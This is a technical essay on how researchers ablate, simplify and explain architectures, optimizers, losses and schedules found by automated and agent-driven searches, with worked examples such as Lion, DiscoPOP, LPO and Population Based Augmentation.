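Papers on agents that design networks often contain an ablation study, but it usually removes part of the agent rather than part of the network. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) replaces the language model's starting design with a published network, and separately compares tuning only the training recipe with searching over recipe and architecture together. The second comparison separates the recipe's contribution from the architecture's, but doesn't test individual parts of the architecture. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026), on networks that learn to solve physical equations, replaces the language model that plans the search with fixed rules. The resulting designs were equally accurate on all five problems, though on one of them the language model's were 2.5 times smaller. None of these experiments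 shows which parts of a winning network make it perform well.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that produced far more candidates for reduction than the Primer search did. Its agents looked for better forms of linear attention, in which a model updates a fixed-size memory with each word instead of looking back at all earlier words. Starting from a design called DeltaNet, they trained 1,773 variants with 20 million weights each. The researchers retrained about 150 of the best at 340 million weights, counted 105 as improvements on the state of the art, and trained five of those at 1.3 billion.

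The best of the five, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet. It differs from DeltaNet in several ways that a leave-one-out study could separate. It adds local and global paths to DeltaNet's memory, gives each path its own gate so that one can gain weight without another losing it, and lets each head learn how long to retain what it has stored. Xu and colleagues describe these parts but give no results with any of them removed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same numbers of experiments and successful designs, describes its five finalists as a selection from diverse design philosophies. That variety is useful for a survey, but comparing designs that differ in many ways at once can't isolate what any one difference contributes.

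Xu and colleagues offer three substitutes for controlled ablation. In one, a language model compares each new design with its parent and siblings during the search and infers what the individual changes contributed. They describe this as "approximating an ablation study" without extra training runs. However, the system's instructions ask for bold changes and discourage small tweaks, so a parent and its child may differ in several ways. Each comparison also relies on a single run of each design. Among the 105 designs are two similar ones that share the name FusionGateX. At 340 million weights, their training losses were almost equal, at 3.4298 and 3.4291, but their average test scores were 43.37 and 42.48. The table of 105 designs lists advantages of 0.27 to 2.48 points over a stronger baseline, Gated DeltaNet, so a gap of 0.89 points between two similar designs is large.

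They also had a language model count the components mentioned in the written motivation for each design. The 105 successful designs concentrate on gates and convolutions more than the others do. This is a useful hint about where to look, but a component can be common because successful designs inherited it. About 78% of the successful designs found after the first 900 experiments had a parent among those 900. A component might also have survived because it raised a design's rating from a language model, which made up a third of the score and covered qualities such as novelty and elegance.

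The third substitute comes closest to an insertion study. The system summarised what the successful designs had in common as a set of rules about routing, gating and stability, and applied these to three other kinds of model. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in GLA, but only by 0.35 in Mamba2 and 0.14 in HGRN2. The gain in GLA is some evidence that at least some of the rules are useful. However, the system applied the rules all together, and the researchers report a selected variant for each kind of model, so part of the smaller gains could come from picking the best variant.

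Even the size of the improvement to be explained is uncertain. The five finalists trained on the same amount of text as DeltaNet but processed it 18% to 32% more slowly, so DeltaNet would have seen more text in equal training time. AdaMultiPathGateNet, the finalist with the most elaborate gate, beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points overall. Its gate combines signals at three levels, with a minimum setting and a penalty to keep it from closing off paths. A reduction study might find that most of the design's added parts can be removed without hurting performance.

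### A design that would be easy to reduce

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a more compact discovery. Sixteen agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started from another form of linear attention, Gated DeltaNet-2, and found Context-First DeltaNet. With 150 million weights, it lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 34.93 to 33.84. The paper's ablations remove features of the agent team, such as specialist backgrounds or private notes, and don't change the architecture.

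The record of how the agents arrived at the design nevertheless supplies a list of components. Gated DeltaNet-2 stores what it has read in a matrix, and what it retrieves depends on the query. One agent added a vector m that contributes the same information to every query. Others added a learned reference point μ, from which the matrix measures its addresses, and a normalizer κ that corrects for the shift this causes. The final change concerned the order of updates. For each word, the model computes the error δ in what the two memories jointly predict, corrects the vector first, and lets the matrix correct only the error that remains:

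remaining error = (1 − c²β/κ) · δ

c sets the weight of the vector, and β is the average of a set of gates between 0 and 1. At the start of training, c² is 1/128 and κ is 1, so the correction to the matrix shrinks by less than 1%. The design's limits on c and μ keep the reduction below 16% throughout training. If the order matters, it is probably because the vector now receives the whole error instead of what the matrix leaves over.

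Liu and colleagues report that the previous version, which updated the matrix first, had better perplexity than its predecessor but was worse at reasoning and retrieval, so an agent reversed the order. All their training runs used the same seed, so the effect of the reversal could be noise. A proper test would need little new code, since fixing c at zero removes the vector, fixing μ at zero removes the reference point and makes κ equal to 1, and doing both restores the baseline's equations.

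An ablation's results would depend as much on the choice of score as on the choice of parts to remove. During the search, the agents saw scores from a retrieval test that takes little compute. It gives the model the first piece of the answer and checks whether the model would continue correctly. On the simplest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Context-First DeltaNet scored 98% on this test and the baseline scored 25%. When the models had to produce the whole answer themselves, the new design scored 1% and the baseline 19%. Averaged over all the retrieval tasks, the new design still scored higher when producing whole answers, 29.8% to 25.8%, but its lead was much smaller than on the test used in the search, where it scored 50.0% to the baseline's 28.9%. An ablation scored on the search test could therefore make a component appear essential to a skill that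 the finished model lacks.

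## How are discovered optimizers and loss functions taken apart?

A discovered optimizer or loss function is usually a formula of a few lines, made up of terms and constants. Deleting one of these may leave a formula that can't train a network at all, such as an update that ignores the gradient. Algebra can sometimes prove that a term does nothing, as it did for Primer's version of layer normalization. It therefore helps to simplify a discovered formula on paper first, which leaves fewer parts to ablate.

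### Lion: from 21 statements to six

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved the optimizer Lion from a program for AdamW. At each training step, the program receives a network's weights w, their gradient g (how the loss would change if each weight increased) and lr, the current value of the learning-rate schedule. It returns an update for the weights and can store two numbers per weight, m and v, for the next step. AdamW stores a running average of the gradient in m and of its square in v. It divides m by the square root of v, so weights with large gradients don't take much larger steps than the others.

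The search let programs keep statements that did nothing, because a later mutation might put them to use. By the end of a search, about 70% of statements did nothing. The winning program had 21 statements, and Lion has six.

| Part of the evolved program | What the researchers did | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Eight statements whose results never reach an output, such as v − v | Deleted them | Automatic check |
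| m = cosh(update) | Deleted it | The next step overwrites m |
| Clipping the gradient and taking its arcsine | Deleted both | No drop in quality without them |
| Squaring m, taking the square root and dividing m by it | Replaced them with sign(m) | Algebra |
| Two averages, with both m and v stored | Kept two averages, stored one | Algebra, with rounded constants |

The automatic check traces how a single call of the program computes its outputs. The program stores m, so the check counted m as an output and kept the hyperbolic cosine, even though the next call overwrites m before the old value can have any effect.

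Clipping and the arcsine change the numbers, so algebra alone could not justify deleting them. The clip shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds lr. If lr is at most 1, every entry of the clipped gradient lies between −1 and 1, and most are tiny. The arcsine barely changes such numbers (the arcsine of 0.1 is 0.1002). The arcsine also depends on the clip, because it is undefined for inputs above 1. Removing only the clip could therefore break training, but removing both did no harm.

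The sign came from AdamW's division. AdamW divides m by the square root of an average of squared gradients, and the evolved program divides m by the square root of m² instead. That square root is the absolute value of m, so the result is always 1 or −1 (unless m is zero). The search could have inserted a ready-made sign function, but it reached the same operation by altering what it had inherited. With the stored average now called m, Lion's rule is:

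c = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

w ← w − η · (sign(c) + λ · w)

m ← β₂ · m + (1 − β₂) · g

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves the same distance at each step. The current gradient counts for 10% of c but only 1% of the stored average. Lion stores one number per weight instead of AdamW's two, so it needs less memory.

Lion's published β₂ of 0.99 differs from the value the search found. The evolved program first computes m = 0.1g + 0.9v and then sets v to −0.109g + 1.109m. Together these give v ← 0.0018g + 0.9982v, so β₂ should be about 0.998. Chen and colleagues rounded 1.109 to 1.1, and 0.9 × 1.1 gives 0.99. An average with factor β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which is about 560 steps for the evolved program and 100 for Lion. The published results are evidence for the simplified Lion, but an explanation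 of why the original program won the search would have to use the longer average.

### What the ablation of Lion removed

Chen and colleagues tested whether Lion needs two different averaging factors by building simpler optimizers that update one average with a single factor β and take the sign of that average. They trained image classifiers of two sizes on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

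| Optimizer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89 | 80.12 |
| NAdam | 78.91 | 80.32 |
| Sign, single factor 0.9 | 78.23 | 79.54 |
| Sign, single factor 0.99 | 78.19 | 79.90 |
| Lion | 79.46 | 80.77 |

Removing the second factor lowers the score by 0.87 to 1.27 points and makes the sign update worse than AdamW, so Lion's advantage over AdamW can't come from the sign alone. Chen and colleagues write that both simpler versions fall below all five standard optimizers they tested. This is true for the smaller model, but on the larger one the version with 0.99 slightly beat AMSGrad, which scored 79.85. The full rule also did better in a similar ablation on language models.

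All of these versions keep the sign. To measure what the sign contributes, a researcher would have to restore AdamW's division while keeping Lion's two factors. NAdam, a hand-designed optimizer, gives a rough idea of the result, because it also gives the current gradient extra weight but scales the step as Adam does. It did hardly better than AdamW. This suggests that the second factor helps mainly in combination with the sign, although NAdam doesn't let the two factors vary separately as Lion does.

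Lion's advantage also depends on how many examples the network sees per training step. AdamW did best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096. With batches of 32,000, Lion's lead grew to 2.5 points (77.9% against 75.4%). The search had used batches of 64, so it selected Lion under conditions where Lion has little or no advantage over a well-tuned AdamW.

Two later optimizers share part of Lion's rule. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers*, a survey, describes RLion, which replaces the sign with an arctangent because the abrupt jump from −1 to 1 can stop some models from converging. RLion scales the average before taking its arctangent, and a larger scale brings the result closer to a sign. Varying the scale would show how much of the sign's abruptness Lion needs. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a separate evolutionary search that also found sign-based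 updates but kept Adam's adaptive terms. The paper treats this as independent evidence for the sign. This evidence is weaker than an ablation, since a component can also recur because mutations produce it easily.

That search also dropped Adam's bias correction, which compensates for averages that start at zero, and turned on warmup, which starts training with a low learning rate. The paper suggests that either may make the other unnecessary. Training with both, with each alone and with neither would test this.

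### Writing a formula for a learned function

Some searches return a small neural network instead of a formula. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) wrote a formula that imitates such a network and tested whether it could replace the network. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent's policy gives each action a probability. The advantage A measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, and the ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one.

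An update should raise r for actions with a positive advantage A and lower it for the others, but large changes make training unstable. PPO, the standard algorithm, removes the incentive to raise r once it exceeds 1 + ε, and the incentive to lower it once it falls below 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant. This amounts to maximising rA − f(r, A), where f is a penalty that PPO defines by a fixed rule.

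Lu and colleagues added a small neural network to PPO's penalty. The network has eight inputs, all combinations of r and A, and 128 hidden units, giving it about 1,150 weights. To find good weights, they perturbed them at random, trained agents with the resulting penalties, and moved the weights in directions that led to higher reward. They used a single task for this search, controlling a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They named the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

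They had limited the network to r and A partly so that they could analyse it afterwards. A function of two variables fits on one heat map, which here shows whether the objective pushes r up or down at each point. The map had two prominent features:

- *Rollback*: if an action has a negative advantage and its probability has already fallen a long way, LPO pushes the probability back up. PPO only stops pushing it down.
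- *Cautious optimism*: if an action has a positive advantage, LPO pushes its probability up less and less as r grows, and eventually ignores the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors. PPO cuts the push off abruptly.

The researchers then wrote a penalty with both features:

f(r, A) = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 · tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) if A ≥ 0

f(r, A) = max(0, A · ln r − 0.6 · tanh(A · ln r / 0.6)) if A < 0

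A few values show both features. When an action's probability has doubled (r = 2), the upward push is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 but only 0.54 for an advantage of 3. The downward push reverses once r falls below about 0.56 for an advantage of −1, or below about 0.70 for an advantage of −2.

The formula matched LPO and beat PPO on most tasks in the Brax physics simulator, with ten seeds each and PPO's settings unchanged. The search had used only Ant, so almost all of these tasks were new to LPO. But with ten seeds, the comparison could easily have missed a difference between LPO and the formula smaller than about 1.25 times the seed noise.

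The formula could match the network's score for a different reason, so the researchers also compared the entropy of the policies, which measures how widely an agent spreads its choices. On Ant, both LPO and the formula kept entropy well above PPO's level throughout training. This makes it more likely that the formula works the same way as the network.

The heat map also showed sharp spikes near r = 1. In a small insertion study, adding the spikes to the formula brought no improvement. They were missing from a version of the network that the search had trained without starting from PPO's penalty. Lu and colleagues concluded that the spikes were probably a by-product of how they had built the network.

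The whole formula's success doesn't show that both features are necessary. Each feature has its own line, so replacing one line at a time with PPO's penalty would separate their effects. The researchers did vary the network's eight inputs and repeat the search, though for 208 rounds instead of 672. Several sets of inputs worked well, so the explanation doesn't need to account for those particular eight.

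### DiscoPOP: a readable loss with a hidden hump

When a language model writes the loss as code, no one has to extract a formula, but the formula still needs analysis. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose about 100 losses for training a chatbot on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. For each pair, the loss depends on how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the preferred answer:

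ρ = log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

Here π is an answer's probability under the current model and π₀ its probability under the starting model, so ρ begins at zero. With x = βρ, where β is a constant, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−x)), which falls steadily as x rises. Its name is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. The researchers selected a loss that they called DiscoPOP, which blends the DPO loss with an exponential:

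loss = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + s · e^(−x), with s = σ(x / 0.05)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so s gradually switches the loss from almost pure DPO at clearly negative x to almost pure exponential at clearly positive x. The exponential is higher than the DPO loss near zero, so the switch creates a hump. The loss rises from a low of 0.79 at x = −0.12, through 0.85 at zero, to a peak of 0.88 at x = 0.07, and then falls. Every pair starts in the range where the loss is rising, and there, lowering the loss means moving towards the rejected answer.

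Lu and colleagues suggested that the unusual shape might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness. The shape also helps to explain when DiscoPOP fails. The top of the hump stays at x = 0.07, so it lies at ρ = 0.07/β. This is 1.4 at β = 0.05, the value used in the search, but 7 at β = 0.01, so ρ must rise much further before the loss starts to push the model in the right direction. When the researchers trained a model with β = 0.01 to write positive film reviews, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones. With β at 2.5 or more, the hump becomes narrow and steep as a function of ρ, and training collapsed after a spike in the loss.

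Another proposed loss, CELL, happens to be an ablation of the gate, since it mixes the same two functions but fixes s at 0.5. PADLL, also among the proposed losses, is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9 if ρ is zero or positive and by 0.45 if it is negative. The search scored losses on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of ten. The other columns give win percentages against GPT-4 and against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a different chat test.

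| Loss | MT-Bench | Wins against GPT-4 | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained for the paper | 7.888 | 11.23 | 78.72 |
| DPO, official released model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 75.75 |
| CELL (gate fixed) | 7.925 | 10.27 | 71.75 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 81.10 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 79.27 |

The gate seems to have no effect on MT-Bench, but holding it fixed lowers the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points against GPT-4 and 7.5 against the starting model. The two DPO models give a rough idea of the noise, because they use the same loss but come from separate training runs. They differ by 0.078 on MT-Bench, nearly three times DiscoPOP's gain over the first of them, so MT-Bench is too noisy to rank these losses. In the same two AlpacaEval comparisons, they differ by 0.8 and 3.0 points, well below the gate's effect in each.

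The blend alone doesn't seem to help, since CELL did worse than both DPO models on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that a good loss may need to blend the two functions, but the gate seems to contribute more in these results.

Comparing DiscoPOP with PADLL may show what the gate contributes. The exponential's slope is 1 + e^(−x) times that of the DPO loss, so it is nearly twice as steep just above zero. Outside the narrow region where the gate switches, DiscoPOP therefore resembles PADLL in giving less weight, relative to DPO, to pairs where the model has moved towards the rejected answer. CELL gives those pairs more weight, and it did worse. If this difference in weight explains the results, DiscoPOP needs neither the exponential nor the hump.

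A test on summaries of Reddit posts complicates this explanation. In a length-corrected comparison with human-written summaries, DiscoPOP won 81.9% of the time and PADLL 76.1%, so PADLL isn't a full substitute. DPO did best, at 82.8%, so DiscoPOP has no advantage over it to explain on that task. Raising the constant in the gate from 0.05 to just above 0.10 would test the hump more directly, because by calculation this removes the upward slope at zero but keeps the gate.

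### Rules without a formula

In some discovered algorithms, the rule is a neural network too complex to plot, as in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). In hand-designed algorithms, the agent usually predicts something chosen in advance, such as its future reward. In an earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the search discovered what the agent should predict as well as how to learn from the predictions. Predictions discovered this way have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

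Oh and colleagues found that the predictions in their rule contain information about events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and the entropy of the agent's future policy. This is a clue to how the rule works, but the rule may not use that information. Testing whether it does requires removing the prediction and training new agents.

The effect of removing a part is harder to interpret in a learned rule than in a formula. If researchers remove a prediction that the rule uses but don't retrain the rule, it receives inputs unlike any in its training, and the agents may do badly for that reason alone. If they repeat the search without the prediction, the new rule may carry the same information in another way, so the prediction will seem unimportant even if the original rule relied on it.

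Watching what happens during training can help explain a loss function even when its formula is available. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes two evolved losses that change how an agent estimates future rewards, which DQN, a common baseline, tends to overestimate. One of the losses, DQNClipped, contains a term that lowers the estimates when they grow too large. The researchers found that this term acts early in training, when overestimation is a risk, and that the loss then reverts to the ordinary squared error. Someone who removed the term late in training might wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

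### What each method loses

Deleting terms keeps the clearest link to the program the search found, because every change has a stated reason. Even so, rounding a constant shortened Lion's memory from about 560 steps to 100. The method also requires a program to start with.

Writing a substitute formula reduced about 1,150 weights to two constants, but the formula contains only what the researchers noticed on the heat map. This method is also practical only for functions with few inputs. A grid with 50 values per input has 2,500 points for two inputs and 6.25 million for four, and no one can view four dimensions at once.

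Probing works on rules of any size, but it doesn't replace the network. A researcher can learn that a prediction anticipates large rewards without learning how to write a rule that uses it.

Which of these methods to use depends largely on whether the search produces code or network weights, which its designers decide before it begins. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers have rarely compared the different ways of discovering such algorithms. The two formats can also be combined. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches over adjustable functions instead of code, and proposes pairing its learned function with the loss that DiscoPOP's search found. Researchers could ablate that combination by deleting terms from the code, but they would still need a plot or a fitted formula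 for the learned part.

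## Does a discovered schedule or training recipe depend on its details?

A schedule is a setting that changes during training, such as a learning rate that rises for the first few hundred steps and then falls. A schedule returned by a search may contain many values, and some of its ups and downs may be accidents. A researcher can't simply delete a schedule, because training needs some value at every step. Instead, the researcher trains again with a replacement that keeps only some of the schedule's properties:

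- *Replay*: a fresh run follows the recorded schedule. If it does worse than the original run, the schedule may have suited only that run.
- *Constant value*: the setting stays at the schedule's final or average value. If the score holds up, the change over time is inert.
- *Shuffled order*: the run uses the same values for the same lengths of time, but in random order. This tests whether the order matters.
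- *Smooth curve*: a simple curve follows the schedule's overall trend. This tests whether the finer detail matters.

### Schedules found during a single run

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained many networks at once, each with its own settings. At intervals, a network that was doing badly copied the weights and settings of a better one, changed the settings at random and continued training. The sequence of settings that led to the best network is a schedule. With 40 networks learning to act in simulated 3D environments, average performance was 106% of human level with this method, compared with 93% with random search.

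To find out whether the changes over time mattered, the researchers compared the full method with runs that used its final settings throughout training. The changing settings did better, but a final value can be a poor choice of constant. On one task the method had gradually lowered the learning rate, and a rate suited to the end of training is probably too low for the beginning. It is also unclear from the description whether the runs with fixed settings copied weights from one another. If they didn't, that could account for part of the difference.

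Jaderberg and colleagues tested copying weights and copying settings separately, with 20 networks on four tasks. The average score was 57.5 for random search, 55.3 when the networks copied only weights, 43.4 when they copied and changed only settings, and 68.4 when they did both. So the settings may have helped only networks that also inherited the weights those settings had suited. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues, 2026) warns that a schedule found during training may work only for the run that produced it. Replaying the schedule in a new training run would test this.

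On English-to-German translation, the discovered learning rate schedule was much like the one experts had tuned by hand. It started small, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed. Dropout, the rate at which training randomly switches off parts of the network, rose almost tenfold, fell back, and slowly rose tenfold again. Jaderberg and colleagues write that human experts don't consider schedules like this.

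Some of that path could be due to chance. Each change multiplied a setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and the winner could have accumulated up to 200 changes. Fifty random changes would spread a setting that has no effect by a factor of about four (one standard deviation). Replaying the run with a smoothed version of the dropout schedule would show whether its ups and downs helped.

### Shuffling an augmentation schedule

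Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019) used the same method in *Population Based Augmentation* to schedule data augmentation, the random changes (such as rotating an image or inverting its colours) that discourage a network from memorising its training images. A policy sets how often and how strongly to apply each of 15 operations, and the schedule gives a policy for each epoch, or pass through the data. The researchers trained sixteen small networks on 4,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

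The researchers then discarded these networks and replayed the schedule in larger ones, on all 50,000 training images. They stretched the schedule to fit some of the larger networks, which trained for 1,800 epochs instead of 200. It still lowered the error in every network they tried, so its benefit didn't depend on the weights of the networks it was discovered with.

They ran their other three controls on one of these networks. The baseline in the table is Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a square of each image. "Gain kept" is the improvement over Cutout divided by the full schedule's improvement.

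| Augmentation | Test error (%) | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout only | 3.08 | 0% |
| Full schedule | 2.576 | 100% |
| Final policy throughout | 2.76 | 63% |
| Same policies in shuffled order | 2.66 | 83% |
| Policy drawn at random for each batch | 2.89 | 38% |

The full schedule's figure is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.062, but each control ran only once, so the difference between the schedule and a control has a standard error of about 0.068. Drawing policies at random is worse than the schedule by 4.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Shuffling the order is worse by only 1.2 standard errors, so these results don't support the paper's claim that it significantly lowers accuracy. Using the final policy throughout is worse by 2.7 standard errors here, and it was also worse in all four other networks, where it kept 43% to 89% of the gain.

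Ho and colleagues suggest that the schedule helps because it starts with easy augmentations and adds harder ones later. If so, shuffling the order should make the results much worse. But the shuffled schedule did better than random drawing, which uses the same policies in the same proportions. Keeping one policy for several epochs may help, whatever the order. One run of each is not enough to settle the question.

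A constant policy can also do better than these controls suggest. AutoAugment, an earlier search for a fixed policy, reached 2.68% on the same network, and on the most accurate of the five networks it scored 1.48% to the schedule's 1.46%. The schedule therefore isn't necessary for this level of accuracy, although finding it took about 5 GPU-hours compared with 5,000 for AutoAugment. The schedule also often inverts colours, which AutoAugment hardly ever does on these images.

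### What survives in a learning-rate schedule

Naganuma and colleagues searched over whole families of learning-rate schedules. They write the learning rate at step t as

s(t) = α · φ(t/T)

where T is the total number of steps, φ is the schedule's shape, with values between 0 and 1, and the base learning rate α sets its height. Every shape got its own best α from a grid of 16, so no shape lost merely because its learning rate was too high or too low.

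The main experiments trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 8 million weights on Wikipedia text. For most schedule families, the image search tried 3,600 shapes with ten seeds each, then retrained the best hundred with 100 seeds. Seven of the eight families start with a warmup, and six of those then lower the learning rate. The eighth can start and end at any rate and peak at any time.

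Even in this last family, the best schedules had a warmup followed by a decay. Across families, warmup took 10% to 30% of training and decay took the rest. For schedules with both features, the base learning rate affected the result much more than the choice of family did.

The exact shape of the decay still made some difference. On CIFAR-10, the popular cosine schedule, which falls along half a cosine wave, ended with a training error of 9.2%, while the best flexible families of schedules reached 6.3% to 6.4%. One of these families raises the cosine curve to an adjustable power, and this one extra parameter gave about the same gain as curves with several control points. On Wikipedia text, the best schedules lowered perplexity from 27.2 to about 26.6.

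To check their method, Naganuma and colleagues also ran it on a linear regression problem whose best schedule they could calculate. Some schedules from the search at first seemed to beat this optimum, but when the researchers retrained them with 1,000 seeds, the optimum beat them all. The apparent advantage probably came partly from choosing the luckiest of 3,600 shapes. The optimal schedule has no warmup. It keeps the learning rate high for most of training and then lowers it sharply, so warmup doesn't help in every kind of training.

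A search under slightly different conditions almost always returns a slightly different schedule shape. To find out whether these differences matter, the researchers tested the best schedule from each condition under all the other conditions. Changing β₂, an averaging factor in the AdamW optimizer, had no convincing effect on which shapes worked well. Weight decay had a strong effect, and higher values favored a later fall in the learning rate. With a weight decay of 0.001, the schedule chosen for that value reached a perplexity of 27.05 on Wikipedia text, while the schedule chosen without weight decay reached 29.2. At 0.01, the figures were 69 and 122, but both are so poor that few people would train with that much weight decay.

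In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) use a more informative constant-value control. They compare a schedule with a run that stays at the peak learning rate and stops when the sum of its per-step learning rates matches the schedule's. For example, a linear decay from the peak to zero over 10,000 steps has about the same sum as 5,000 steps at the peak. The two runs tend to end at similar losses, and the remaining difference measures the effect of the decay.

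Luo and colleagues built a formula from these two parts, fitted it to a few training runs, and searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. In a language model with 400 million weights, the schedule they found beat both the cosine schedule and a tuned version of the hand-designed warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of training before lowering it. The discovered schedule has much the same shape as warmup-stable-decay. This similarity is not evidence that warmup or decay is necessary, because the researchers fixed the warmup in advance and considered only schedules in which the rate never rises afterwards.

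Their long constant phase differs from the gradual decay that Naganuma and colleagues found. Task difficulty may explain the difference. According to the theory in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), decay from the beginning works best for easy tasks, while a long constant phase works best for hard ones. The theory also implies that a schedule can achieve the best possible rate of improvement without having exactly the optimal shape. The best time to start lowering the learning rate therefore seems to depend on the task and on weight decay, while small changes to the curve seem to matter much less.

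### Recipes written by specialist agents

Agents that edit code can change a schedule along with everything else in a training recipe. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a specialty, such as architecture or optimization, and a shared log of earlier trials. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and worked on three public recipes.

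| Task | Measure | Start | Final | Trials | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE, a language-model benchmark (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time in seconds (lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

These are improvements of 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. Ning and colleagues credit them to the following edits:

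- In Parameter Golf, which limits a language model and its code to 16 megabytes, the agents added gates to attention, rescaled some layers and changed how the recipe compresses the weights. They also added a term to the loss for updates that the model makes during evaluation.
- In NanoChat-D12, they switched every layer to a faster form of attention and used the time saved to train on more text. They also added a learned bias to the model's output.
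- In Airbench96, they skipped most of the accuracy checks during training, cut training from 45 epochs to 42, raised the peak learning rate and shortened the warmup.

This credit is based on the order in which the search accepted the edits. As in the papers on architectures found by agents, the ablations remove features of the search, such as the shared log, not parts of the result. After 200 trials on Parameter Golf, the agents reached 1.0731 with the log and 1.0774 without it.

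*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also ablates the search instead of the recipe. Its agents looked for the best language model they could train in 20 minutes and kept a written playbook of lessons from earlier experiments. Removing the playbook worsened the best score from 0.970 to 0.994 bits per byte. But when the researchers repeated the experimental stage of the full search five times, the best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 and also averaged 0.994, so the playbook may have made no difference. Hogan and colleagues call exhaustive ablation prohibitive because a search takes about 40 hours. Ablating a finished recipe would take much less time, since each training run lasts 20 minutes.

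### Why a logged gain is not a contribution

Suppose that a search starts from a baseline B and accepts the edits e₁, e₂, …, eₙ in that order. Where higher scores are better, the gain in the log for edit k is

gₖ = f(B with e₁ to eₖ) − f(B with e₁ to eₖ₋₁)

where f is the measured score. The gains add up to the total improvement, which makes them look like shares of the credit. But each one measures an edit with all the earlier edits present and all the later ones absent. Apart from noise, the first gain is an insertion effect and the last is a leave-one-out effect. The gains in between are neither.

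In NanoChat-D12, the change to attention raised the score by only 0.0077. The next accepted edit, which trained on more text, added 0.0334. Two further edits to data and schedule added 0.0212, and the output bias added 0.0003. In the log, the attention change accounts for about 12% of the total gain. However, a run has to finish within 90 minutes, and Ning and colleagues report that the faster attention freed the time for the extra text. Restoring the old attention might therefore push the final recipe over the limit, and cutting the text to fit could lose much of the gain logged for the data edits.

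The attention change may also matter less than this suggests. The paper describes a setting for the amount of training data that rose from 12 to 100 and then to 130. If the original recipe left much of its 90 minutes unused, some of the extra text would have fit without faster attention. Running the original attention with as much text as fits in 90 minutes would separate the effect of the attention change from that of the extra text. The data edits also probably changed the same setting more than once. If so, the final recipe contains only the last value, and a leave-one-out study should treat those edits as one component.

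Luck also inflates the logged gains, because the search accepted any valid score that beat the previous best, however small the difference. The 36 accepted edits in Parameter Golf improved the score by an average of 0.00024, and one late step, from 1.072251 to 1.072246, improved it by 0.000005. The system warned an agent that progress had stalled if its last five trials had all changed the score by less than 0.0005. Some of these edits may well have no effect, but the log doesn't show which ones.

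In Airbench96, a recipe counts only if its average accuracy over ten seeds reaches 96%. One trial with a higher peak learning rate took 25.165 seconds but was rejected because it reached only 95.956%. Halving the warmup raised accuracy to 96.008% and cut the time to 25.146 seconds, and this recipe was accepted. The difference in accuracy is about five of the 10,000 test images. Gains in the log are measured against the previous accepted recipe, so this trial's gain also includes the effect of the higher learning rate. In an ordinary leave-one-out test, restoring the longer warmup would add about 0.02 seconds and disqualify the recipe. To measure what the shorter warmup contributes, a researcher would have to restore the longer one, lengthen training until accuracy reaches 96% again, and compare the times.

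## Which choices matter across a whole search space?

An ablation study measures how much a component contributes to one particular design. When So and colleagues removed squared ReLU from Primer-EZ, they learned how much it helps a Transformer that already has the convolution, but it might help more or less in a different network. A search also scores many designs besides the winner, and researchers can use those scores to find out which choices separate good designs from bad ones across the whole search space.

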